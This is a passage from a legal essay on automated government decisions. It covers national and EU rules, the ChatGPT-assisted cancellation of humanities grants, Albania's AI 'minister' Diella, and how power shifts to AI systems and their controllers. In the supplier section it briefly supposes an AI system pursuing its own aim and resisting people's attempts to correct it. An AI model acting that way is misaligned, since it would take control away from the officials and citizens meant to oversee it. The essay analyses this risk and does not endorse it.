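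Tax and social law are more permissive. Authorities there may automate a decision unless something about the case requires an official, and they decide themselves whether to automate (Guckelberger 2024, *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*). Bavaria dropped the limits of section 35a in 2022, but it requires regular checks that an algorithm is appropriate, objective and cost-effective. Authorities there must also offer people advice and a hearing by non-digital means.

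Finland's rules on automated decisions came into force on 1 May 2023. The Administrative Procedure Act, as translated by the state's legal database, Finlex (2003), lets an authority automate a decision if the matter needs no case-specific consideration or if an official has already provided it. For instance, an official could decide that a claimant had a good reason for applying late, and software could then calculate the payment and issue the decision. Unless the decision granted everything she asked for, the recipient can demand a correction free of charge, and software may not decide that demand.

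Each automated decision in Finland must also state that software made it and where to find the formal decision that introduced the automation. That formal decision records when an agency handed the task to a machine, a record most countries lack.

Finnish agencies apply the rules cautiously. Traficom, the transport agency, does not use learning AI for automated decisions, and Finnish Customs does not automate sanctions. But at the patent and registration office, PRH, software drafts some decisions that an officer then checks and finalises, and these fall outside the rules. An agency can therefore avoid the rules by having an officer finalise each decision, even if the officer checks very little.

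### Self-learning systems in France

In 2018 the French parliament let agencies base individual decisions solely on an algorithm, and it did not exclude discretionary decisions. A group of senators objected that officials would stop judging individual cases, and that self-learning systems would apply rules the administration itself did not know.

The Constitutional Council upheld the provision on 12 June 2018. It reasoned that the software would apply rules and criteria that officials had defined in advance, so the executive was not abandoning its rule-making power. The Council also relied on three safeguards in the law. The agency must tell the person that an algorithm made the decision, it may not decide an appeal by algorithm alone, and the system may not process sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without the required notice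 has been void.

The Council added its own condition that an agency must control its system, including any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled her case. An agency therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

Whether a decision can be fully automated thus depends in German law on how much choice the statute leaves, and under the French ruling on whether officials know and control the rules that the software applies. The Council's reasoning probably excludes a large language model as the sole basis for a decision. Although the model's parameters stay fixed until the developer updates it, an agency could hardly explain in detail how it reached a particular result.

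### A letter that nobody had decided to send

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Australia's Federal Court considered whether software can produce a legal decision at all. A tax officer had entered data into a template system, which generated a letter to Mr Pintarich. The letter appeared to say that about A$839,000 would settle his tax debt, including interest. He paid, but the tax office later demanded more interest. It argued that nobody had decided to waive that interest, because the officer had not read the letter before it went out.

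Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office, holding that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. Judge Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with technology, since agencies now make many decisions with little or no human thought.

Kerr had the better argument. The majority's rule limits what a machine can do to a citizen, but it also lets an agency disown a letter that a citizen has relied on. It could also make automated decisions harder to challenge, because Australian law often lets courts review only a "decision". Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as the decision of the responsible minister or official. This keeps someone answerable for the result, although that person may never have seen the case.

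### The European Union's Article 22

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies to both companies and public bodies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that Union or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly rely on the last exception, so Article 22 often requires a legislature to act before an agency automates such decisions. The article does not distinguish between rule-bound and discretionary decisions.

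In December 2023 the Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid. Schufa, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it, even if a bank employee formally refuses the loan. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report the objection that this replaces a clear test of whether a human took part with an uncertain test of how much the human's judgment mattered. The uncertainty is a drawback, but under the old test a bank could have avoided Article 22 by having an employee confirm each result without reviewing it.

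In February 2025 the Court ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to assess her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. Any information claimed as a trade secret had to go to a court or regulator, which would decide how much of it she could see.

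In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to the Union's digital laws. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of when they are allowed. It would also let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could make it. The proposal had apparently not become law by late 2026. It would change little for public bodies, which would still need a law authorising the automation.

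The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, keeps the general ban on fully automated decisions only for significant decisions that use sensitive data. Software may make other significant decisions if the people affected are told and can comment, contest the result and get a human to intervene. These duties don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision, and ministers can define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act does not settle whether a statute that gives a decision to a named official allows software to make it in the official's place.

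### A benefit claim with a hardship exception

Suppose a statute grants housing benefit to people who earn less than €2,000 a month. It also says the benefits office "may" pay someone above the limit if refusal would cause particular hardship. Lena applies online, and software processes her claim. The table shows roughly how the rules would treat four versions of her case.

| Lena's claim | German social law | French law | Article 22 |
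|---|---|---|---|
| She earns €1,900; the software approves | Allowed | Allowed, with notice | Allowed if a law authorises it with safeguards |
| She earns €2,080 and says nothing more; the software refuses | Allowed, unless something in her file calls for an official | Allowed, with notice and human involvement in any appeal | The same |
| She earns €2,080 and mentions large debts | An official should decide | Allowed if the office defined the hardship criteria in advance | The same |
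| She earns €2,080 and mentions the cost of treating an illness | An official should decide | Not allowed | Also needs her explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest |

German social law protects Lena only if she mentions her hardship or her file shows it. The office must consider relevant facts she reports that the software would miss, but a claimant who does not know about the exception may get an automated refusal that no official has reviewed. French law would at least require the office to tell her that an algorithm had made the decision.

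If the benefit fell under Germany's general Administrative Procedure Act, an official would have to make the hardship decision because the provision uses the word "may". Parliament could change that by writing that the office "must" pay in cases of particular hardship. The courts could then probably review the whole decision, so section 35a would no longer bar full automation, although judging hardship would be just as hard for software.

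Under the 2025 ruling, the office might have to explain to Lena that she would have qualified with an income of €1,999. If an official signed the refusal, the office could argue that Article 22 did not apply. After the Schufa ruling, that argument would probably fail if the official had relied heavily on the software's result.

### The Learned Societies ruling

In May 2026, an American court examined an agency's use of a language model. The National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds scholarship, had cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million in April 2025. McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, found that two young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had chosen which grants to cancel. Neither had worked in government or assessed grants before.

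President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The Endowment's staff rated its grants by their relation to DEI and marked many as unrelated. Justin Fox, one of the DOGE employees, then looked for more grants to cancel by pasting short descriptions into ChatGPT and asking, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and an explanation under 120 characters. He did not define DEI or know how ChatGPT interpreted it. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses.

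Fox added the answers to the lists of grants to cancel. Michael McDonald, the Endowment's acting chairman, asked him to spare some grants, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and his colleague rejected the request, and DOGE sent the cancellations under McDonald's name. McDonald did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT.

Judge Colleen McMahon held that the cancellations violated freedom of speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. Congress had given power over the grants to the Endowment's chairperson, and a presidential order could not transfer it. She called McDonald's signature "a fig leaf". When the government tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's answers, she replied that DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results, so the classifications were the government's own (Ascher, 2026, *A Judicial Wake-Up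 Call on Government by AI*). Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that she permanently blocked the government from enforcing the cancellations.

The ruling does not forbid agencies to use language models. DOGE would have lacked authority even if it had chosen the grants by hand. If McDonald had written the prompt and decided for himself, the plaintiffs would have had a weaker argument about authority, though the constitutional objections would have remained. McMahon did not rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, whose ban on arbitrary decisions is the most obvious ground for objecting to reliance on a one-line answer from a chatbot. The ruling is a district court judgment, so it does not bind other courts.

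The case also shows how easily an agency can hide its use of AI. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. ChatGPT's role emerged only after McMahon ordered fuller disclosure and the government produced about 3,700 more. A grant recipient who did not sue would probably not have discovered it. French or Finnish law would have required the agency to disclose a fully automated decision from the start.

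### Removing discretion from the rules

A ban on automating discretion does not stop a legislature from removing the discretion. Parliament could replace the hardship exception in Lena's case with a duty to pay anyone whose rent exceeds half of her income. Software could apply that rule, but people with other kinds of hardship would get nothing. An agency can do something similar without going through parliament by adopting internal guidelines that bind its officials. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer treat such guidelines as a borderline case under section 35a.

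Governments were replacing judgment with rules long before modern AI. *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (Bell 2021) describes how the US Social Security Administration turned the broad question of who is too disabled to work into a five-step procedure. In the last step, a grid gives a yes or no for each combination of age, education and physical capacity. Such rules make decisions more consistent and easier to check, but they also apply to people they shouldn't. Bell's example is a 1960 rule that barred airline pilots from flying once they turned 60, even though many older pilots had a lower risk of a heart attack than some younger ones.

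In 2016, Arkansas replaced nurses' judgment with an algorithm for deciding how many hours of home care disabled people needed. According to The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, the program cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Software can therefore produce absurd decisions even when it applies fixed rules perfectly, and a ban that covers only automated discretionary decisions would not prevent them.

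The German rule is still useful because it requires a legal provision before an agency automates a decision. If legislators want to remove a hardship exception so that software can decide, they have to do so publicly, and opponents can explain who will lose. However, an ordinary majority is normally enough to make such a change, even if it affects millions of decisions, and internal guidelines don't need a legislative vote at all.

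### How often reviewers overrule a system

Most of these laws stop applying, or apply less strictly, when a human reviews the result. Their value therefore depends on whether reviewers notice mistakes and correct them.

Some of the clearest experimental evidence comes from medicine. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. All of the radiologists could see the images and had the training to disagree with the suggestions. The least experienced chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

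However, officials do not necessarily trust machines more than people. In three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The problem may therefore be deference to advice in general, which would also affect an official who signs a draft written by a contractor.

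Some officials who review automated decisions almost never change them. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. The software may have been nearly always right, but if it was wrong in 5 per cent of cases, the clerks corrected at most about one mistake in nine.

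A child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had better results. Its staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, with help from a computer-generated risk score. A technical fault produced some wrong scores, and Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow these than correct ones, even when departing from a score required a supervisor's approval. The staff had their own information about each family, so they could sometimes tell that a score looked wrong.

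An agency can make review more than a formality by giving reviewers independent information and enough time to use it. It could also test reviewers by inserting cases with known errors, as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons. The share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch is a much better measure of review than the share of all decisions they overrule. None of the laws described here sets a minimum for either share.

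### The case for automation

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr found no bar to machine learning in American limits on delegation. Coglianese also believes machine learning can improve decisions. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), he and Alicia Lai argue that critics should compare software with real officials, who get tired, have prejudices and treat similar cases differently. A 2007 study of American asylum decisions, for example, found that a Colombian applicant in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of success with one judge and an 88 per cent chance with another in the same building.

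American courts consider the risk of error, the claimant's interest and the cost to the government when they decide what procedure the constitution requires before the government takes away a benefit. If software made fewer mistakes than officials at a lower cost, it might meet this standard better than they do. Adding a human reviewer would not necessarily help, since Bell notes some evidence that letting officials override an algorithm produces no better results than following it.

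Bell's main objection is that, under administrative law, the government should judge people individually, using criteria it has announced. Machine learning finds correlations that may predict well but not make sense as reasons for a decision. His example is an algorithm that infers which shoes a person likes from the fruit she buys for breakfast. A similar correlation might show that people like Lena often manage without housing benefit, without showing that Lena herself can. Courts would probably reject a regulation based on such a correlation even if it predicted well.

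The Regulatory Review adds that judges cannot tell whether a model relied on something the law excludes, such as race, because its explanation may not give the real reason for its decision. Officials can conceal their reasons too, but lawyers can question them under oath. Fox and McDonald had to testify in the Learned Societies case, and their testimony helped establish who made the decision and how.

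Coglianese's argument is strongest where someone can later check whether a decision was right, such as a finding that a tax return understated income. It is weaker for a hardship exception. A model could learn to predict what officials would have decided, but the statute requires someone to judge whether an applicant deserves help, and whoever makes that judgment should be able to answer for it. Coglianese and Lehr accept a similar limit for rule-making. Bell reports that they expect machine learning to play a smaller role there because the process involves value judgments.

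Inconsistent human decisions are still a problem, but agencies can get some of the benefits of automation without letting a machine decide. Bell describes a program called Insight, which the Social Security Administration uses to find errors in draft disability decisions and to identify judges whose decisions differ markedly from those of their colleagues.

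## Whether a government that uses AI has transferred power

In 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court faced the question of whether officials who use software can transfer a power to it, in a case about Diella, an AI "virtual minister". On 8 October the court rejected the case without ruling on the merits, but it also declared that no use of AI can transfer a public power.

### Albania's virtual minister

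Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a virtual minister, in September 2025, shortly before his fourth term began. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he said it would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption, but his government gave no details of how humans would supervise it. Two presidential decrees then gave the plan a legal form by making Rama responsible for setting up and operating the virtual minister. Decree 331 of 12 September also appointed Rama, and decree 333 of 15 September also appointed his cabinet. When Diella addressed parliament by video that month, Rama gave it the floor, explaining that the decree had made Diella part of his responsibilities (Koha, *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*).

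Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the court to annul those passages. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister a responsibility that appears in neither the constitution nor any statute. NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025) reported their view that only parliament could create a body of ministerial rank.

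The court considered three possible constitutional grounds for hearing the case, according to its announcement, printed in full in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). It can review normative acts, meaning general rules, but these passages concerned one person, the prime minister, and by themselves created no competences or state bodies. It can settle disputes between state organs over their competences, but the 39 members had no standing to bring one because they were neither a party to the dispute nor directly harmed by it. It can also review whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but it found that Diella held no such office, whatever the decrees called it.

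The full reasons followed on 9 November. The judges described Diella as a platform without legal personality that cannot act independently and helps process procurement data, according to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026). They concluded that the rules on who may be a minister do not apply to a program. They also did not consider Diella a ministry, because it has no organisation, assets or legal liability of its own, as the news agency ATSH reported in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

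Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, would have struck down the passages. They argued that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also refused to treat Diella's title as a matter of image, because it conflicted with the legislation on how the cabinet and the administration are organised.

The dissenters have the better argument about eligibility. Under the majority's reasoning, the court could review the appointment of a minister who fails one of the conditions for office, but not the appointment of a "minister" that fails all of them because it isn't a person. The majority can reply that nobody had given Diella a minister's powers, so there was little to annul. But a government that appoints a minister in name should probably have to justify using the title.

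Although the court declined to decide the merits, it said that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, and that responsibility always stays with the body or official that the law empowered. The judges also set conditions for public use of AI, including a clear legal basis, human oversight, and a way to suspend the system if its data may have been manipulated (Radio Nacional, 2026). One judge agreed with the result but objected that the majority had examined questions nobody had raised, which might prevent others from bringing them to court later.

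Diella does less than its title suggests. It began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* reports that the government counted 972,000 interactions by that September and said 36,000 recent documents carried Diella's digital seal. Its work on tenders had barely begun a year later. El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found Diella's role in procurement still unclear. The head of the procurement agency told the network that the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications.

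Rama has also described Diella much more narrowly than he did at its launch. In El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026), he says that the government is delegating only fast data processing to it, not final decisions. On these facts, the court was right that the government had not transferred any power. However, the court's general statement would also apply if Diella chose the winner of every tender.

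### Power as a legal right

The court's statement reflects a formal view of power, in which a competence belongs to whoever the law gives it to and only the law can move it. If an official uses software to compare bids, the award is still legally her decision, as it would be if she had used a calculator. On this view, using AI is never a transfer of powers. The usual definition of a transfer supports this view, because a transfer gives an outside body a right to decide, and a program cannot hold rights.

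The formal view has practical advantages. Albania's opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or assisted a fraud, and suggested the programmer. Under the formal view, the official who legally holds the power remains responsible and cannot blame the software. The view may also help a losing bidder. If the official never considered the bids, the bidder can argue that the competent body made no decision and that the award is therefore unlawful.

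Saying that a government "cannot" transfer a power may mean only that the law would not recognise the transfer. A thief cannot transfer ownership of a stolen car, because the law does not recognise the sale, but the owner is still without the car. Similarly, an official who lets a program decide may keep the legal power to decide but lose control of the outcome.

A much older example is the British monarch's power to refuse assent to a bill. No bill becomes law without royal assent, and no statute has ever removed the monarch's right to withhold it. But the last monarch to do so was Queen Anne in 1708, and hardly anyone today would say that the king decides what becomes law. The legal rules alone therefore give a misleading picture of who makes British law. Parliament never voted to transfer this power to itself, and historians could not name the day it moved.

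The formal view also affects when people can go to court. In Albania, members of parliament could not challenge the arrangement as a whole, partly because the decrees created no new competences. If Diella later evaluates thousands of tenders, each losing bidder may have to prove that the official in that case did not actually decide. The Irish Supreme Court let Crotty sue before ratification because afterwards it would have been too late. Adopting an AI system does not bind a government as ratifying a treaty does, but a court that examines only single decisions will still review the arrangement only after officials have come to depend on it.

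### Power as control over outcomes

On the functional view, power lies with whoever or whatever determines the outcome. Suppose an official receives 300 bid evaluations a day from an AI system and signs each in ten seconds without reading it. Every contract goes to the company the system ranked first. Her signature makes the awards valid but has no influence on who wins. On this view, she has transferred her power, even though no law has changed.

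Courts already reason this way in some fields. In *Meroni*, the European Court of Justice treated a delegation of wide discretion as an actual transfer of responsibility. The Irish distinction between exercising and surrendering sovereignty depends on whether the state keeps a real choice. In the American case about humanities grants, Judge McMahon looked past the chairman's signature to find out who had chosen the grants to cancel. A strict formalist would have had no reason to ask who chose them unless someone challenged the signature itself.

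But taken literally, the functional view counts too many decisions as transfers of power. In *Carltona*, a 1943 case about the requisitioning of a factory, the English Court of Appeal accepted that ministers cannot personally take the thousands of decisions made in their names. Officials may take them, and the minister answers to parliament. If every decision a minister did not read were a transfer, she would transfer most of her powers as soon as she took office. In fact she has only delegated them, since she can still overrule her officials. But drawing this distinction changes the test from who settled a particular outcome to who could have settled it differently.

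Under an automatic rule, an outcome can depend entirely on a calculation without the people who made the rule losing any power. Many countries, for example, raise state pensions each year in line with inflation. The statistical office publishes a figure, and that figure determines what millions of people receive, usually without any official reconsidering it. This does not give statisticians power over pensions, because parliament chose the formula and can replace it.

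Persuasion is harder to classify. A minister who reads an AI system's analysis, questions it and is convinced has made a decision, even if she would have decided otherwise without it. If her agreement counted as a transfer of power, so would agreement with any good memo from a civil servant. It is less clear whether cabinet members have transferred power when they receive a final recommendation from AI on every subject, as in the United Arab Emirates. They may agree because the advice is good or because they no longer have another source of information to test it against, and their votes would not show which.

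The formal view is therefore better for identifying who must answer for a decision, and the functional view for identifying who made it. A government that uses AI will rarely transfer powers in the strict sense. But an official can keep a legal power and lose control over how it is used. Citizens then lose much of what the rules on transfers protect, because the people they can hold responsible no longer make the choices.

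### The system and its supplier

The Albanian court said that a program has no legal personality. Diella therefore cannot hold a right, but an AI system may still gain control when officials lose it, because legal personality is a poor guide to who decides. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, although a river cannot make decisions. A program with no rights can determine who gets a contract if nobody checks its rankings.

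In many such cases nobody has gained power. Suppose a model trained on past awards has learned to score bids higher when they are written in a certain style, and this decides some contracts. The official does not know about it, the supplier did not intend it, and the government never asked for it. The official has lost influence that no other person has gained, which is the kind of loss that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. The system itself would literally be the recipient only if it pursued an aim of its own and kept doing so when people tried to correct it, so calling a chatbot such as Diella the recipient is only a figure of speech.

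The supplier is a more familiar recipient of power. Albania's information agency, AKSHI, developed and runs Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. A supplier has power over public decisions if it can change the results without the government's agreement, or withdraw the service. It can have this power without wanting it. For example, an update meant to shorten a model's answers might also change how it ranks road contracts in a country the developers hadn't considered.

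Governments have long depended on companies for payroll systems and databases, and a contract can require notice before each update. But a change in a model's decisions can be harder to notice than a change in salaries, which people complain about within a month. If an update makes a model rank three bids in a hundred differently, the losing companies can't know that they would have won the week before. Contracts therefore help only if the agency also tests each version on the same set of past cases and compares the results.

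A government can reduce this dependence by running an open model on its own computers, but the supplier then can't refuse a use it objects to, and that ability to refuse limits what the state can do to its citizens. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, notes that when DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 to sort replies from federal employees, Meta could not refuse, because it had already released the model for anyone to download. Meta attaches licence conditions to its models and could object in court, but it cannot switch off a copy that somebody else is running.

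### The people who command the system

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and a former Justice Department lawyer, is mainly concerned with power moving within the state. He argues that AI will concentrate authority in the American presidency through five mechanisms. Four of them widen what a president can do:

- AI-assisted attacks on power grids or banks could make emergencies permanent. Courts usually defer to presidents in an emergency, and more than 40 declared national emergencies are already in force.
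- Automated surveillance could let the government punish every violation of the law. Until now a lack of staff has forced officials to choose which cases to pursue, and Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that they would ignore minor ones.
- The government could send each citizen personalised messages at almost no cost, and the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech.
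- In national security, systems that nobody can fully explain would operate behind official secrecy, often too fast for Congress to intervene.

The fifth mechanism gives the president control over how the executive branch uses its powers. Supporters of the "unitary executive" theory hold that all executive authority belongs to the president, and the Supreme Court has moved towards their view. Rozenshtein argues that the main obstacle to this control has always been practical rather than legal, because one person cannot direct nearly three million employees, who can delay an instruction, misread it or never hear of it.

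He thinks AI could remove that obstacle in stages. In January 2025 federal employees received an email offering deferred resignation, and DOGE used Llama 2 to classify the replies. DOGE later asked employees to describe their week's work and used AI to assess whether the work was essential. The same technology could search all official messages for signs of dissent. The White House could then train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and require every agency to run its drafts through the model. The model would supply a presidential opinion on matters no president has time to consider, such as organic food labels or wetland permits. Staff would occasionally check a sample of its answers with the president.

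The Diella case shows why the formal view does not count this kind of shift as a transfer. If an American agency head signs what the president's AI model recommends, every legal power stays where Congress put it. The rules on transferring powers to international bodies do not cover this either, because the president is not an outside body. The change would still matter to anyone who relied on the agency's independence, or on an official who might have called an order unlawful.

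Rozenshtein presented the argument in a lecture, and it is a forecast with limited evidence behind it. Sorting replies to an email is a much smaller task than directing every agency. Statutes also give many decisions to named officials, and the ruling on the humanities grants confirmed that a presidential order cannot move such a decision to somebody else. The president also won't have an opinion on everything. If he has never thought about organic labels, the model's answer is a guess shaped by whoever chose its training material. The president would gain control over agencies, but in practice a few members of his staff would hold some of that control.

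A defender of the unitary executive could welcome the change. Voters elect the president but not civil servants, whose resistance can block lawful policies that a majority voted for. Rozenshtein concedes that such a system would fit the Supreme Court's own reasoning about democratic accountability. He answers that delay, professional independence and dissent within the administration protect citizens from tyranny. This is persuasive for unlawful or abusive orders, but less so for ordinary policy changes that officials dislike. A model that enforced the president's wishes would remove resistance to both.

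One remedy he suggests is a law requiring the executive to get congressional authorisation before deploying highly capable AI systems. If the president vetoed it, Congress would need a two-thirds supermajority in both houses to override the veto and keep this power.

Albania may face a smaller version of the same problem. Jorida Tabaku, a Democratic Party member of parliament, warned in El País that AI could become "a black box that centralises power". In November 2026 Diella presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. If many contracting bodies rely on one system, influence will pass to the people who run it, even if Diella makes no decisions.

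Those people may have interests of their own. Prosecutors have charged AKSHI's director over allegedly rigged tenders, although nothing suggests that anyone used Diella for this. A company may have to bribe officials in many offices to corrupt an ordinary procurement system, but it might need to bribe only the few people who maintain a central AI system.

### How to tell whether power has moved

These cases suggest examining who sets the system's goals, who can reject its results, how often anyone does, and who can change the system.

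A goal shows that officials are in control only if it is specific. Telling a system to find "the best bid" leaves most of the decision open. For example, one company might offer to build a clinic for €10 million and score 70 out of 100 for quality, while another asks €11 million and scores 85. If price is scored in proportion to the lowest bid, the cheaper bid gets 100 points for price and the more expensive one gets 91. The more expensive bid wins by about 88 points to 85 if price and quality count equally, but the cheaper one wins by 91 to about 89 if price counts for 70 per cent. The result changes when the weight of price passes 62 per cent, so whoever sets the weight chooses the winner. Officials make that choice if they publish the weight in advance, but no official makes it if the system infers the weight from earlier awards.

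A right to refuse does little for someone who lacks the time, information or job security to use it. Rozenshtein imagines a military system that detects an intrusion at 3:47 a.m. and has disabled a foreign power's air defences by 3:50. An officer learns of this at 3:51 and the president at breakfast. Both have authority over the system, but neither had a chance to stop it. A reviewer faces a milder version of this problem if they must justify their decision in writing when they disagree with a system but not when they agree.

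It is easy to count how often officials refuse to follow the system but hard to interpret the figure, as with the clerks in the Polish job centres. A long decline in refusals is more worrying than a low number, since an unused right can lapse in practice, as the monarch's right to refuse royal assent did. After ten years without a refusal, an official who overrules the system may have to explain herself to colleagues who have never seen anyone do so.

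Knowing who can change the system helps to identify who has gained the power that the official lost. That may be the supplier, a technical agency or a leader's office, and the ability matters most when one of them can change the system without telling the others. The table applies all four indicators to Diella, the humanities grants and the presidential model that Rozenshtein imagines.

| | Diella in late 2026 | The humanities grants | A presidential model |
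|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goals | The prime minister's government; the criteria for tenders are unclear | The president in general terms; a DOGE employee in the prompt | The president, and the staff who choose the training material |
| Who can refuse | The competent official, according to the Constitutional Court | The acting chairman in law, but DOGE in practice | Agency heads and their staff, perhaps at the risk of dismissal |
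| How often anyone does | Unknown; its work on tenders is still in development | The chairman asked to spare some grants, and DOGE rejected the request | Unknown, since nobody has built it |
| Who can change the system | AKSHI; Microsoft and OpenAI for the underlying technology | The DOGE employee for the prompt; OpenAI for the model | White House staff; also the supplier, unless the model is open |

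No single row is enough to show that power has been transferred. Nobody overrules the inflation figure used to set pensions, but this is harmless because parliament chose the formula in public and can amend it. In the grants case, power had moved from the chairman to DOGE. Using ChatGPT made the choices worse, but neither ChatGPT nor OpenAI controlled them.

Outsiders can rarely see any of this. For them to do so, an agency would have to record which version of a system it used, who approved each change, and when a reviewer disagreed. Albanian officials could still require these records in Diella's specifications before it evaluates its first tender. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that the procurement system will soon include a second assistant, Gjoni.

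## What makes a transfer hard to reverse

A government that lets an AI system evaluate tenders or benefit claims usually keeps the legal right to stop using it, but may not be able to manage without it. Practical reversibility is whether a state could take a power back, how quickly and with what losses, regardless of its legal right. Constitutional courts have mostly examined the legal right. The best evidence on practical reversibility comes from the United Kingdom, the only member state to have left the European Union.

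### The right to leave the Union

The Lisbon judgment required every transfer to be revocable in principle. The Treaty of Lisbon made this easier to show because Article 50 gave member states an express right to withdraw for the first time. A country may leave without giving reasons, even if all the others object. If the two sides reach no agreement, membership ends two years after the country gives notice, unless all the governments extend the period. The Federal Constitutional Court added in paragraphs 329 and 330 of the judgment that only the departing country can judge whether it has followed its own constitution. The court concluded that European integration "is not irreversible" and that the Union had not become a state.

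The right to leave supported the judgment but was not enough to justify it. If it had been, the judges would have had no reason to protect five fields of national politics or demand a stronger role for parliament.

The court treated revocability as a legal question and did not ask, in these paragraphs, how many officials Germany would need to regulate its own chemicals after leaving the Union, or what currency it would use. The treaties contain no procedure for leaving the euro while staying in the Union, and no country has tried. The court's restraint is understandable, because a judge can interpret a withdrawal clause more reliably than she can predict the consequences of using it. But the right to leave is of little use to voters if leaving would ruin their country.

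### What Brexit took

Britain took four and a half years from its vote to leave the European Union to recover the powers it had transferred. The vote was on 23 June 2016, and the government gave notice under Article 50 on 29 March 2017. The House of Commons rejected the withdrawal agreement three times, and the other member governments extended the deadline three times. Britain left on 31 January 2020, but European law continued to apply until the end of that year.

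The United Kingdom took longer to use the powers it regained by leaving the European Union than to regain them. The government postponed full import controls on EU goods five times. Physical checks on many animal and plant products began only in April 2024, nearly eight years after the Brexit referendum.

Official bodies have estimated several of the costs:

| Cost | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
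| Departments' preparations up to January 2020 | At least £4.4 billion | National Audit Office, 2020 |
| Civil servants working on the exit at the peak in October 2019 | About 22,000 | National Audit Office, 2020 |
| Main programmes for the new goods border | At least £4.7 billion | National Audit Office, 2024 |
| Financial settlement with the Union | £35 billion to £39 billion | UK Treasury, 2018 |
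| Long-run loss of productivity, compared with staying | 4 per cent | Office for Budget Responsibility |

The figures measure different things. Most of the settlement covered commitments that the United Kingdom had made as a member. The 4 per cent is a forecast of losses from new trade barriers, roughly £100 billion a year in an economy of the country's present size. This is by far the largest cost, but a ministry that stopped using an AI system would not face a comparable one. The preparations and the border programmes are a better guide to what it costs a state to resume work it had given up.

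The government had to start some of this work almost from nothing. The European Commission had negotiated Britain's trade agreements since 1973, so the government hired a former New Zealand trade diplomat, Crawford Falconer, as its chief trade negotiation adviser. It also set up a Trade Remedies Authority to investigate unfairly cheap imports. The Health and Safety Executive took over the regulation of chemicals but lost access to the safety data that companies had filed with the European agency. The government estimated that filing the data again would cost industry about £2 billion, and it has repeatedly postponed the deadlines.

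In other respects, leaving was easier for the British because they had kept their own currency and their officials had always applied most European law themselves. Parliament copied the existing European rules into British law, so very little lapsed on the day they left. But the reversal was incomplete, because many European rules on goods still apply in Northern Ireland to avoid a hard border with the Republic.

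### The value of keeping an option open

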